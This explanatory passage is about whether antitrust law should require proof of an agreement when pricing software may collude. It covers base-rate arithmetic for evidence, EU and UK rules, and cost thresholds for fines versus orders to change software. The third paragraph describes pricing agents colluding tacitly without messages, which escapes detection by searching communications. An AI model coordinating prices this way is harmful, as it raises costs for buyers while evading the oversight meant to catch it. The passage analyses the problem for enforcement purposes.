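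Opponents worry about punishing independent decisions. A seller that sees its rival's price cannot reasonably ignore it, and a rule against considering rivals' likely reactions would be hard to obey. Software may also make collusion harder. The Third Circuit cites research by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, who found that better forecasts make sellers more tempted to undercut rivals when buyers are likely to accept high prices.

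The base-rate arithmetic gives opponents another argument, because proof of an agreement works like a second test whose errors are mostly independent of the price screen's. Suppose investigators find incriminating messages in 60% of cartels and misread innocent messages as incriminating in 1% of honest markets. If the original screen flagged a market and investigators then found such messages, the probability of collusion would rise from 10% to about 87%. Without the agreement requirement, courts would depend much more on price evidence and tests of the software.

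That protection has a serious drawback if agents collude without communicating. A search for messages will catch none of these cases, however harmful they are, because there are no messages to find. Direct tests of how an agent reacts could replace messages as independent evidence, but researchers have not yet measured how often those tests would flag competitive software in real markets.

European law does not require a formal agreement. Mayer Brown reports that the Commission can also act on concerted practices or exchanges of information. The CMA's market investigations may not need proof of any understanding between firms. Firms that break the UK's ban on anti-competitive agreements risk fines of up to 10% of their annual turnover.

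An order to change the software could be easier to justify than a fine because it usually costs an innocent firm less. If missed collusion costs five times as much as a mistaken fine, the cost formula justifies a fine when the probability of collusion is above 17%. If a mistaken order costs a fifth as much as a mistaken fine, the threshold for an order is about 4%. A market with a 10% chance of collusion would then qualify for an order but not a fine, provided that the order did not remove features that help the firm compete.
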